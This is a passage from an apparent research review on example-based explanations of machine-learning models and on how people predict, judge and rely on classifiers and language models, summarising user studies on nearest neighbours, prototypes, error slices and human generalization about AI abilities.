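The students' choices also helped to improve the models, so their agreement is not the only evidence that the choices were right. In the patch-based bird model, the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird and background was 71.9%. Removing the marked concepts raised this to 74.4%, and retraining the model to avoid them raised it to 79.4%.

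The patches made the task much easier than the one in Müller and Klausing's study. If a patch shows only bamboo, the cue cannot be the bird, so students did not have to compare ten scenes to find which of their many shared properties mattered. They had also been warned that backgrounds were a likely problem. The patch study shows that people can recognize a visible, isolated cue when they know what kind of cue to look for. It had no group without the warning and no group that saw complete scenes, so it cannot show which advantage mattered more.

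### Guessing weak spots from groups of errors

Developers also use examples to find out where a model performs badly. A slice discovery algorithm finds groups of similar images on which the model makes many errors, and a person then tries to describe what the images in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether those descriptions were correct.

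Fifteen students with some knowledge of machine learning studied groups of 20 photographs that contained the same type of object, such as a giraffe or a train. Red borders marked the photographs in which a model had failed to detect the object. For each group, participants described where they thought the model performed badly and selected the photographs that fitted their description. The researchers then collected new photographs that matched the description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object.

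Participants wrote 180 descriptions, and the researchers found enough matching photographs to test 136. The tested descriptions were correct 35% of the time for random collections of errors, 49% for groups from an algorithm called PlaneSpot and 73% for groups from one called Domino. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant.

A description that fitted more of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of groups from the two algorithms. People also disagreed about what the photographs had in common. Three participants saw each group, and they all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and three different descriptions for 30%.

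Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people by favouring errors. Suppose a model misses 25% of stop signs, whatever the weather. If the dataset contains 400 snowy stop signs, the model will miss about 100 of them, and an algorithm could fill a group with 20 of those. "Stop signs in snow" would then seem an excellent description of the problem, even though snow makes no difference to the model's accuracy. To discover this, a viewer would also need to see the 300 or so snowy signs that the model detected.

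Several participants asked for more photographs than the 20 they saw. One wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to find out "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Many existing tools would return the images most similar to those that support the user's idea. Johnson and colleagues propose retrieving images that contradict it instead, which here would be snowy stop signs that the model detected.

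## Predicting a model's decisions from similar cases and prototypes

Most people who see an example-based explanation are trying to understand one decision from a few similar cases, not looking for a flaw. Suppose an app labels a photograph "western gull" and shows three western gulls from its training data. The user may want to predict what the app will call the next gull, judge whether this label is right, or decide whether to rely on the app's answer instead of their own.

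Someone can do well at predicting a model's answer, judging whether that answer is correct, or making accurate decisions with the model's help, and still do badly at the other two. An experienced birdwatcher can judge a bird-identification app's answer without knowing anything about the app. A novice who has watched the app label every dark-backed gull "western gull" can predict its next answer, but can't tell whether that answer will be correct. Someone who accepts every answer the app gives will do fine if it is nearly always right, but will have learned nothing about it. Studies of explanations that use similar cases often seem to contradict one another because they measured different outcomes.

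### Predicting the output

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as baseball. Most of the photographs that didn't show baseball showed other sports. Participants made 60 predictions in three blocks of 20 and learned the classifier's answer after each prediction. In the first block, everyone saw only the photograph. In the other two, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours.

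By the last block, people with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly and people without them 12.8, a statistically clear difference. But the classifier was right on 14 photographs in every block, and people could nearly always tell whether a photograph was about baseball, so someone who always expected the classifier to be right would have scored about 14. People with neighbours barely beat that score. Those without them scored below it, so they must have predicted more errors that never happened than errors that did.

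Participants predicted the classifier's answer better when more of the neighbours matched it, which suggests that many went along with the majority. The neighbours stayed on the screen until the end, so the experiment cannot show whether people had learned anything they could use without them. As the people who saw neighbours got better at predicting the classifier, they got worse at labelling the photographs themselves. They labelled 98.9% correctly in the first block, then 92.4% and 93.4%, while the other group stayed at about 98%.

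Text may be harder to learn from. In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that detects propaganda by measuring how far a sentence is from 20 learned prototypes. Each prototype is a list of numbers that people can't interpret, so the explanation shows the training sentence closest to each of the five most influential prototypes. Participants saw either these five sentences or five random ones, then predicted the classifier's answer by choosing "definitely", "probably", "probably not", "definitely not" or "no idea".

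People were right 50% of the time with the classifier's own examples and 43.3% of the time with random sentences. Blind guessing would be right 40% of the time. But people chose "no idea" in 23.3% of trials with random sentences and only 8% with the classifier's examples. Excluding those answers, accuracy was about 56% with random sentences and 54% with the classifier's examples. The classifier's examples made people more willing to answer, but there is no sign that they made the answers more accurate.

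The test contained equal numbers of right and wrong classifications. People correctly predicted 57% of the right ones and 43% of the wrong ones, as belief projection would predict. This also agrees with Hase and Bansal's forward test on film reviews, in which prototypes did not help either. Glasgow and colleagues' participants had two advantages. They got feedback after every prediction, and common features are easier to see in four photographs than in five sentences.

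### Models that match parts of images

Some image classifiers compare an input with prototypes in order to reach a decision, so the examples they show are part of the calculation. The best known is ProtoPNet. In the version that researchers tested with people, it had ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, each corresponding to a small patch of a training photograph. The network turns every region of a new photograph into a list of numbers and measures the distance *d* between that list and each prototype. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) gives the similarity as

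$$s = \log \frac{d^{2} + 1}{d^{2} + \varepsilon}$$

where ε is a small number that keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. ProtoPNet finds the best-matching region for each prototype and adds up the similarities, with weights, to score each species. The user sees pairs of patches, as if to say that this part of the bird looks like that part of a known one.

A related model, ProtoTree, arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each step it checks whether a prototype is present in the photograph, using the similarity

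$$s = e^{-d^{2}}$$

This is almost the rule psychologists use for human similarity, except that it squares the distance. But it measures distance between the network's lists of numbers, and people may not see the same cases as similar.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested both models on birds, with 50 people in each study. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanation. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its matching patches and judged whether it was correct. In another, they chose the correct prediction from four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

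| Model | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed | Chose the correct prediction from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The four-way task used only photographs that the models had classified correctly, so choosing the correct species also meant predicting the model's output. For ProtoTree, participants made the last two decisions in the tree by judging whether each prototype was present. Someone who agreed with the model 58% of the time at each decision would score about 34%, so participants did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They understood decision trees, since they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly.

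The matches seem to be the problem. Participants also rated how similar the paired patches were, and their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant correlation with ProtoPNet's either. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, reproduces a case in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to prototypes that may look quite unlike the bird to a person. The survey describes the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved.

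Participants still valued explanations. Across all of Kim, Meister and colleagues' studies, which also covered heat maps, people said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was more accurate, on average by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that these tests were partly unfair to the models because people may understand the points on a rating scale differently and the tests hid the models' similarity scores. ProtoPNet also marks each match with a rectangle, which can include part of the bird even when the network responded to the background. A viewer who sees a wing inside the rectangle will infer that the network matched the wing, even if it matched some leaves.

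Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the region where activation was above 70% of its range, and compared six prototype-part models on birds, cars, and cats and dogs. They asked separately whether people can understand a prototype, whether it looks to them like the region it matched, and whether the final decision makes sense. A person might recognize a prototype as a beak and still see no beak in the region the model matched with it.

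An accurate outline can also mislead. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* points out that the numbers the network compares with a prototype may depend on the whole photograph, not just the outlined region. For example, the network might match two beaks partly because both birds are on water, and people couldn't tell this from looking at the cropped beaks.

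A single prototype can also respond to two unrelated things. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents an interface for repairing such prototypes. Users look at several patches that match one prototype and decide whether the patches can be split into two distinct groups. If so, they sort the patches, the system splits the prototype in two, and the users judge whether each new set is more consistent than the original. The user changes the model to fit a concept they already have instead of having to work out the model's concept.

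### Judging whether the model is right

To judge an answer, people need some idea of what a correct one looks like. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers a network's readings of handwritten digits, each with three similar examples from the training data. Half the digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and half came from Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants first saw a standard version of every digit.

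Excluding neutral ratings, people recognized 77% of the network's errors on familiar digits but only 43% on Kannada ones. They accepted nearly all the correct readings of familiar digits and 90% of the correct Kannada readings. Everyone saw neighbours, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether seeing them helped. Earlier experiments by Eoin Kenny and colleagues, which Ford and Keane summarize, included people who saw no neighbours, though only for familiar digits. People who saw neighbours still recognized the errors, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw none.

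The way a method picks neighbours could produce this effect. Suppose a network misclassifies a 4 with an almost closed top as a 9. If the method then searches the training data for the 9s most similar to the input, it will return 9s that look like 4s, and the mistake will seem reasonable.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried a different choice. Their method builds a typical image *P* of the predicted digit by taking the median value of each pixel across the training images. It also finds the regions that matter most for recognizing that digit. It then picks the three training images *N* with the lowest value of

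$$L = \sum_{i} \lVert M_{i} \odot (N - P) \rVert^{2}$$

where each mask *M<sub>i</sub>* keeps only the pixels in one important region. The image that the user is trying to judge does not appear in this formula, so the selected cases are closer to prototypes than to neighbours. On average they lay further from the input than ordinary neighbours did (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the typical image (4.14 against 5.55).

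Ninety-eight people judged 36 of the network's readings of Kannada digits, half of which were wrong. Those who saw the new examples judged 70% correctly and took 12.9 seconds per item, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for those who saw ordinary neighbours. They also rated the network's errors lower on a five-point scale of agreement (2.49 compared with 2.83), while ratings of correct readings hardly differed. Trust, satisfaction and perceived helpfulness did not differ significantly.

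These examples probably worked by teaching people what each Kannada digit normally looks like. This helps people catch errors, but they learn little about the network. Participants did not have to predict the network's readings, and examples that resemble the input less might well have made that harder.

An explanation can also improve people's opinion of a model just after it has failed. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a network tries to recognize people's sketches. When the network failed, users who saw typical examples felt they understood it better and thought it more capable. Examples meant for comparison did not always have this effect, perhaps because they sometimes exposed the network's limitations. If so, they may have been more informative than the typical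 examples, but the study can't confirm this because it measured users' impressions.

### Relying on the model's advice

People advised by a model can err by rejecting a correct answer or accepting an incorrect one. In a separate task, Das and colleagues asked people whether sentences contained propaganda. Without help, people were right 59% of the time. With the classifier's prediction and its five examples, they were right 84% of the time when the classifier was always correct and 26% of the time when it was always wrong. They did worse than without help when the classifier was right half the time, but their accuracy rose to 67% when it was right 75% of the time. (The researchers created these accuracy levels afterwards by selecting which responses to count.) The examples were persuasive even without the prediction, lowering people's accuracy to 38% when they came from wrong classifications.

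Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, separated the two kinds of mistake by recording people's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. Their 274 participants used reference pictures to identify the species of 12 birds, seven of which the AI identified correctly. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the others also saw highlighted pixels, two nearest neighbours, or neighbours with highlighting.

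| Explanation | Switched to the AI's correct answer after starting wrong | Gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 11.2% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted pixels | 33.1% | 16.3% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours | 49.0% | 20.7% | 65.4% |
| Neighbours with highlighting | 50.4% | 27.3% | 63.4% |

People shown neighbours were 8 points more likely to accept good advice and 9.5 points more likely to give in to bad advice than people given no explanation, so neighbours increased reliance without making it more selective. Taken together, the two groups shown neighbours gave up correct answers significantly more often than people given no explanation. They also accepted correct advice significantly more often when the comparison included people who saw only highlighted pixels.

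The same participants then predicted the AI's answers for four new photographs, using only the explanation. When the AI was wrong and both neighbours belonged to the species it had named, people shown neighbours did about 34 points better than people shown highlighted pixels. The size of this effect is very uncertain because there was only one photograph for each combination of conditions. Still, the examples could improve prediction and harm reliance at once, because two clear pictures of the wrong species show which species the AI has chosen and also make it look like a plausible answer.

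Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found a more encouraging result in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Twenty-six people, most of them experienced with machine learning, thought aloud as they worked. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases. Participants saw either the features that most influenced the AI's prediction or the two nearest training cases, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer.

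| Task | No AI | AI with influential features | AI with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People who saw neighbours did better than people working alone or the AI alone. The improvement over people working alone was marginally significant for income (p = 0.07) and significant for professions (p = 0.04). People did more than copy the neighbours' true answers, which would have given only 63% accuracy for income and 60% for professions.

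Participants overruled the AI when they already had a strong view of their own, when the explanation conflicted with what they knew about the features, or when they saw a sign that the AI was unreliable. Signs of unreliability seem to have mattered most. Chen and colleagues' counts cover 78 decisions in which the AI was wrong and people had neighbours to look at. People reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 decisions where the AI had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 14 of the other 55. In this small set of cases, whenever the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, its current prediction was also wrong.

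Some people also learned about the task itself. One participant was considering a biography that the AI had labelled "teacher". Its two neighbours were biographies of professors, and all three mentioned "sophisticated" art venues, so the participant correctly chose "professor". This inference was about professors and required no insight into why the AI had chosen "teacher".

### Why similar studies reach different answers

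Chen et al. and Casolin et al. both showed people two nearest neighbours, but only Chen et al. found that the examples helped people without making them more vulnerable to bad advice. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Casolin et al. left out the neighbours' labels, to avoid giving people information that the highlighted pixels did not contain. Their participants could therefore compare the birds but could not see whether the AI had been right about the similar ones.

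An earlier study by Wang and Yin, which Chen and colleagues discuss, did use labelled cases but found that example-based explanations gave no advantage over feature-based ones. It selected only cases that the model classified correctly, so the examples could not show participants that the model had made mistakes on similar cases. The three studies also differ in other ways, and thinking aloud may have made Chen and colleagues' participants more careful. An experiment that varied only the labels would be a fairly simple way to test this account.

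Labels may matter most to people who know little about the subject. In Chen and colleagues' study, the five participants who did worst without the AI averaged 43.8% on their own and 52.5% with neighbours. They could recognize two of the AI's mistakes but didn't know enough to recognize a third. Ford and Keane's participants had no such help with Kannada, and their ability to spot errors depended on how well they knew the script.

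The accuracy of the model can turn the same behaviour into a benefit or a harm. Suppose people start out right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If neighbours have the effects that Casolin and colleagues measured, then the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$\Delta = 7.9\,a(1-h) - 9.5\,(1-a)\,h$$

With *h* at 0.6, neighbours lower accuracy by 0.6 points when the AI is right 58% of the time, as it was in the experiment. They make no difference when it is right about 64% of the time, and they add 2.3 points at 90%. People might behave differently with a much better AI, but the calculation shows why final accuracy alone is a poor measure, since two studies could find opposite effects on accuracy even if their participants used the examples identically.

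### Does the model have to decide by similarity?

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that designers should not explain a model with similar cases unless the model uses similar cases to make its decisions, as a nearest-neighbour classifier does. Dodge told an audience that if you explain any other model this way, "you are lying to people". The explanation suggests a way of deciding that the model does not use.

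Another part of the argument is that distance is a bad guide to a model's decisions. For example, a lender might approve anyone who earns over $50,000. Applicants within $5,000 of someone who earns $90,000 would all be approved, but among applicants within $5,000 of someone who earns $49,000, some would be approved and others rejected. The neighbours do not show where the boundary is. Missing information makes distance even less reliable, since two drivers with identical records may differ in how much they drink.

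Similar cases can undermine the decision they are supposed to explain. In earlier work on predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations of the form "ten people in the training data were identical to this one, and six reoffended". For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome the model predicted.

However, those figures describe what the people did, not what the model predicted for them. A model that always gives the same output for the same input would have made the same prediction for all ten. Showing the model's predictions would remove the contradiction. Showing the outcomes as well would tell users how often such predictions are wrong, and this information helped Chen and colleagues' participants.

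Dodge also reports that people tend to dislike these explanations. Two studies found that people judged decisions less fair when the explanations used similar cases, and a third found that examples persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong. *Cases are King*, by Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, reports a better reception for a system that actually decides by finding the most similar case. The system predicted whether 12 drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, and 89 people rated its explanations. None of the four ways of presenting the cases got negative ratings overall.

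People may mind being compared with strangers more when a loan or their freedom is at stake, and this may explain the difference better than the honesty of the explanation does. Adding the most similar case with the opposite outcome gave participants more information about the boundary, but it lowered ratings of convincingness and trust by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing the most similar case alone.

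The main reply to Dodge is that an inaccurate account of how a model works can still predict what it does. If 85% of close neighbours get the same output as the input, someone who copies a neighbour's output will have a fidelity of about 85%, however the model reaches its decisions. A designer can measure this rate before showing anyone the examples, but has to compare it with a sensible baseline. If the model gives 90% of all inputs the same output, always guessing that output is more accurate than copying a neighbour.

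Glasgow and colleagues' experiment supports the reply. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and its inputs were 4,096 numbers describing each photograph. The neighbours came from a two-dimensional map of those numbers, which inevitably distorted many distances. The explanation was therefore wrong about the classifier's method and, to some extent, its inputs. It still raised people's scores by 1.5 points out of 20, because a random forest tends to treat similar inputs alike even though it never compares them.

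ProtoTree and Das and colleagues' classifier both decide by similarity, yet people could hardly predict either model's decisions. Whether a model decides by similarity matters less than whether people can recognize the similarity and whether it corresponds to the model's output.

The reply defends similar cases only as a basis for prediction. An applicant who sees that the lender also refused three similar people can reasonably expect it to refuse a fourth. They still can't tell whether their income, their debts or their postcode was responsible, and may well pick the wrong one. Dodge considers it better to state which change to the applicant's details would have reversed the decision, but most prefers visual explanations such as charts and saliency maps.

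## Judging what a language model can do from its past answers

Most people who use a language model never see an explanation of it. They decide what else to use it for based on a few of its answers. These answers serve as examples for learning a target concept, the set of questions the model answers correctly. A right answer identifies a question in that set, and a wrong answer identifies one outside it. People who overgeneralize will rely on the model for questions it gets wrong, and people who undergeneralize will do work the model could have done. Users have to judge answers they haven't seen yet, whereas someone deciding whether to accept a single recommendation can inspect it first.

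### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan introduced a notation for this inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). A person starts with a belief *b(x | f)*, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly. After the person sees the model's answer to another question, *x′*, the belief becomes *b(x | x′, f)*. The human generalization function describes how people form the new belief from the observed answer.

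These beliefs affect how well a model performs in practice, because people give it the questions they expect it to get right. Let *h(x | f)* be the share of a model's use that goes to question *x*, and let *t(x, f(x))* be 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. The model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\,t(x, f(x))$$

Every model answers the same questions on a benchmark, so a model that gets right everything its rival does, and more, cannot score lower. In ordinary use, people may ask each model different questions, so the better model can have lower accuracy.

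Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker model can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. A user who realizes that the weaker model can only do arithmetic will ask it only arithmetic questions and get only right answers. A user who concludes that the stronger model can do all mathematics will also ask it about single-variable calculus. If the user asks equally many questions about arithmetic and each kind of calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong.

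The stronger model can be more useful despite its lower accuracy. With 100 questions of each kind, the stronger model gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while the weaker model gives 100 right answers. The user is worse off with the stronger model only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgments online to measure how people generalize. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 types of task in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects such as law, literature and logical puzzles. Participants did not know which model they were judging.

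In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change people's beliefs. For instance, people should learn little about a model's arithmetic from its correct answer about a television sitcom. So the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change beliefs, and used more of these in the main survey. The full dataset therefore contains many more changes of belief than random pairs would produce.

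Wrong answers affected beliefs more often than right ones. For random pairs, the trained model put the average probability of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This asymmetry can be reasonable. Suppose a person expects the model to be right with probability *a* on each of two questions, and let *ρ* be the correlation they expect between its results on the two. Then

$$P(x \text{ right} \mid x' \text{ right}) = a + \rho\,(1-a)$$

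$$P(x \text{ right} \mid x' \text{ wrong}) = a - \rho\,a$$

If *a* is 0.8 and *ρ* is 0.3, a right answer raises the person's confidence from 80% to 86%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 56%. Errors are therefore more informative than right answers when people expect the model to be right most of the time. If *ρ* is zero, neither result should change the person's confidence, which would explain why most random pairs had no effect.

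People can still expect success on one question to predict success on another when it does not. Participants saw Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model, correctly track which positions the players in a football match had swapped. This made them more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identically worded question, but it got that question wrong.

### Larger models and costly mistakes

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's beliefs would match the models' actual answers. Let *y* be 1 if the model answers a question correctly and 0 if not, and let *b* be the person's belief that it will. The score is

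$$\frac{\sum \left[\,y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)\,\right]}{\sum \left[\,y + \alpha\,(1-y)\,\right]}$$

Confidence earns credit when the model is right, and doubt earns credit when it is wrong. The weight *α* is higher when mistakes are more costly. It corresponds to a person who uses the model only when at least *α*/(1 + *α*) confident in its answer. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

| Model | Person needs 50% confidence | 90% | 99% |
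|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. Developers have long since replaced all eight, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

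The reversal is weak evidence even about the models tested. With the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. The figures imply that people would be about 61% confident in Alpaca's wrong answers and 62% confident in GPT-4's. The researchers estimated these beliefs with their trained model and used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap this small could be noise. The score also adjusts for how many questions each model gets wrong, so it measures whether people doubt the model on the right questions, not how many mistakes they would encounter. A model that is rarely wrong could therefore score badly and still cause less harm. The more robust finding is that people were fairly confident in wrong answers from every model.

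### Easy mistakes and hard successes

People expect someone who can solve a hard problem to solve an easier one too. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people apply the same reasoning to AI, based on what humans find difficult.

In their model, a person assumes that an agent has a single level of ability and that its chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Imagine that a strong agent solves 98% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, while a weak agent solves 80% and 10%. An observer who initially thinks that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak should update as follows after seeing one result:

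| Result | Probability that the agent is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Solves a hard problem | 83% |
| Fails a hard problem | 36% |
| Fails an easy problem | 9% |

Hard successes and easy mistakes reveal the most. This is sound reasoning about people, but it works for an AI only if the AI finds the same problems hard. Dreyfuss and Raux represent the difficulty that a person attributes to the AI as

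$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

where *δ<sup>H</sup>* is how hard the task is for people, *δ<sup>A</sup>* is how hard it is for the AI, and *λ* is the degree of projection. Belief projection in image classification is similar, except that there people expect the model to give the answer they would give themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a related effect called self-projection, in which people project their own choices onto AI.

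The tasks were 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved about 82% of them, and its success was unrelated to how many people got a problem wrong. Yet the 911 participants who predicted its answers gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they were too optimistic about easy problems and too pessimistic about hard ones. Another 222 people predicted the answers of a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from 85% on the easiest problems to 30% on the hardest.

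Participants then saw one result and revised their prediction for a different, hard problem. The fitted slopes imply that solving a problem people find hard raised expectations of ChatGPT about 13 points more than solving an easy one, and that failing an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than failing a hard one. For predictions about a person, these differences were 16 and 11 points. Participants therefore applied human ideas of difficulty to ChatGPT, but they treated its mistakes on easy problems as less revealing than a person's. Success on a hard problem may also have raised expectations partly because that problem resembled the one they were predicting, which was hard too.

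Believing that an AI has a single overall ability can lead people to use it for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and was presented as human-like, 55% of participants ended up doing this and 34% used the AI for everything. When it was presented as a "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%.

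People in an earlier sample of 309 were also less likely to use the AI for everything when it was presented as a black box, but they were no more likely to choose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people. The human-like presentation also raised expectations of the AI in general, but it still made people more likely to use the AI for everything after Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for this. Using the AI for everything gave only about 1.2 fewer right answers in 20 than the best policy, while never using it would have given about 4.3 fewer.

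People also react to how strange an error looks. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, 905 current or expecting parents saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, the chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless but the second kind as a less reasonable misunderstanding. Estimates of the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more among participants who saw the less reasonable errors, and 39% of them then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

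### An experiment on the number and difficulty of errors

These experiments suggest that an AI's mistakes on easy tasks will make people less willing to use it than its mistakes on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered experiment with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to produce ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Before each result appeared, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed.

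Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on eight new diagrams, knowing they would earn $0.50 for each one on which the tool succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. This procedure encourages honest bids, because the bid determines whether people get to use the tool but not what they pay.

| Hypothesis | Result |
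|---|---|
| More errors reduce bids | Supported: average bids of $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21 after one, three and five errors |
| Easy errors reduce bids more than hard ones | Not supported: $0.23 against $0.25 (p = 0.16) |
| The effect of difficulty is larger with several errors | Not supported (p = 0.73) |
| Easy errors reduce bids at least as much as two additional hard errors | Supported for three easy against five hard errors, but not for one against three |

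The partial support for the last hypothesis is weak evidence. The researchers counted the hypothesis as supported if bids after the easy errors were less than five cents higher. But two additional errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the hypothesis could meet that threshold even if difficulty made no difference.

The result for difficulty does not prove that people ignore it. Anthis and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed an effect of difficulty as large as the effect of two more errors. Easy errors did lower participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them in general. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones.

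Seeing ten results may also have let participants learn the pattern directly. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and these changes would cancel out in the average. Anthis and colleagues suggest that a tool need not resemble a person as long as people clearly perceive what it can do. For example, people understand that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless at conversation.

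An earlier experiment also suggests that people's judgments of an AI depend more on whether it made an error than on how hard the case was. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ratings of the AI fell by about 30 points when it missed a person who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see.

### When one answer is a good guide to another

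Users know little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, so expecting it to perform as a person would may be a sensible starting point. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this projection an error. Learning about each kind of task separately would avoid false assumptions but take much longer. Projection works to the extent that the tasks people find hard are also hard for the AI.

Judging a language model by its past answers can fail when an error has a cause that does not affect other tasks. Language models have been known for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry", a mistake that would suggest a serious problem in an adult. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a model may receive the word as three chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. In that case, the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. It is a good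 reason to expect trouble with other spelling puzzles, but weak evidence about the model's ability to reason about law or physics.

Success on one task can also mislead people about how well the same system does another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of its accuracy began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. But some carry-over seems reasonable, since participants were using the same assistant and did not know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task.

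Within a task, participants revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule required, given their starting beliefs. This makes a wrong first impression slow to correct, even when people see the right answer after every trial.

People may also expect an AI's abilities to be more even across topics than they are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), participants estimated how well another person or an AI had answered trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. They expected the AI to do better than a person and its performance to vary less from topic to topic. The experiment used language models that are now obsolete, and people's expectations may have changed since.

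*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows why better models may not solve the problem. In the paper, tasks lie along a line, and an AI model knows the answers at scattered points and has to estimate the rest. Its expected squared error is greatest in the middle of a gap between known points, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. If half the gaps are 2 units long and half are 8, the average gap is 5 units. But a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of falling in a long gap, so the average gap that users encounter is 6.8 units.

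Doubling the number of known points shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 units. Errors between known points shrink, but the error in the middle of a long gap is still four times as large as in the middle of a short one. This assumes that developers add knowledge evenly, and they could reduce the difference by adding more of it in the long gaps.

A user who knew where the gaps were could benefit from even a very uneven model by using it only for tasks near the known points. But finding the gaps by trial and error can be slow. Gans shows that it takes longer when tasks differ in many ways and reliability changes sharply between similar tasks, because each answer then reveals little about any other question.

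## What this means for human oversight

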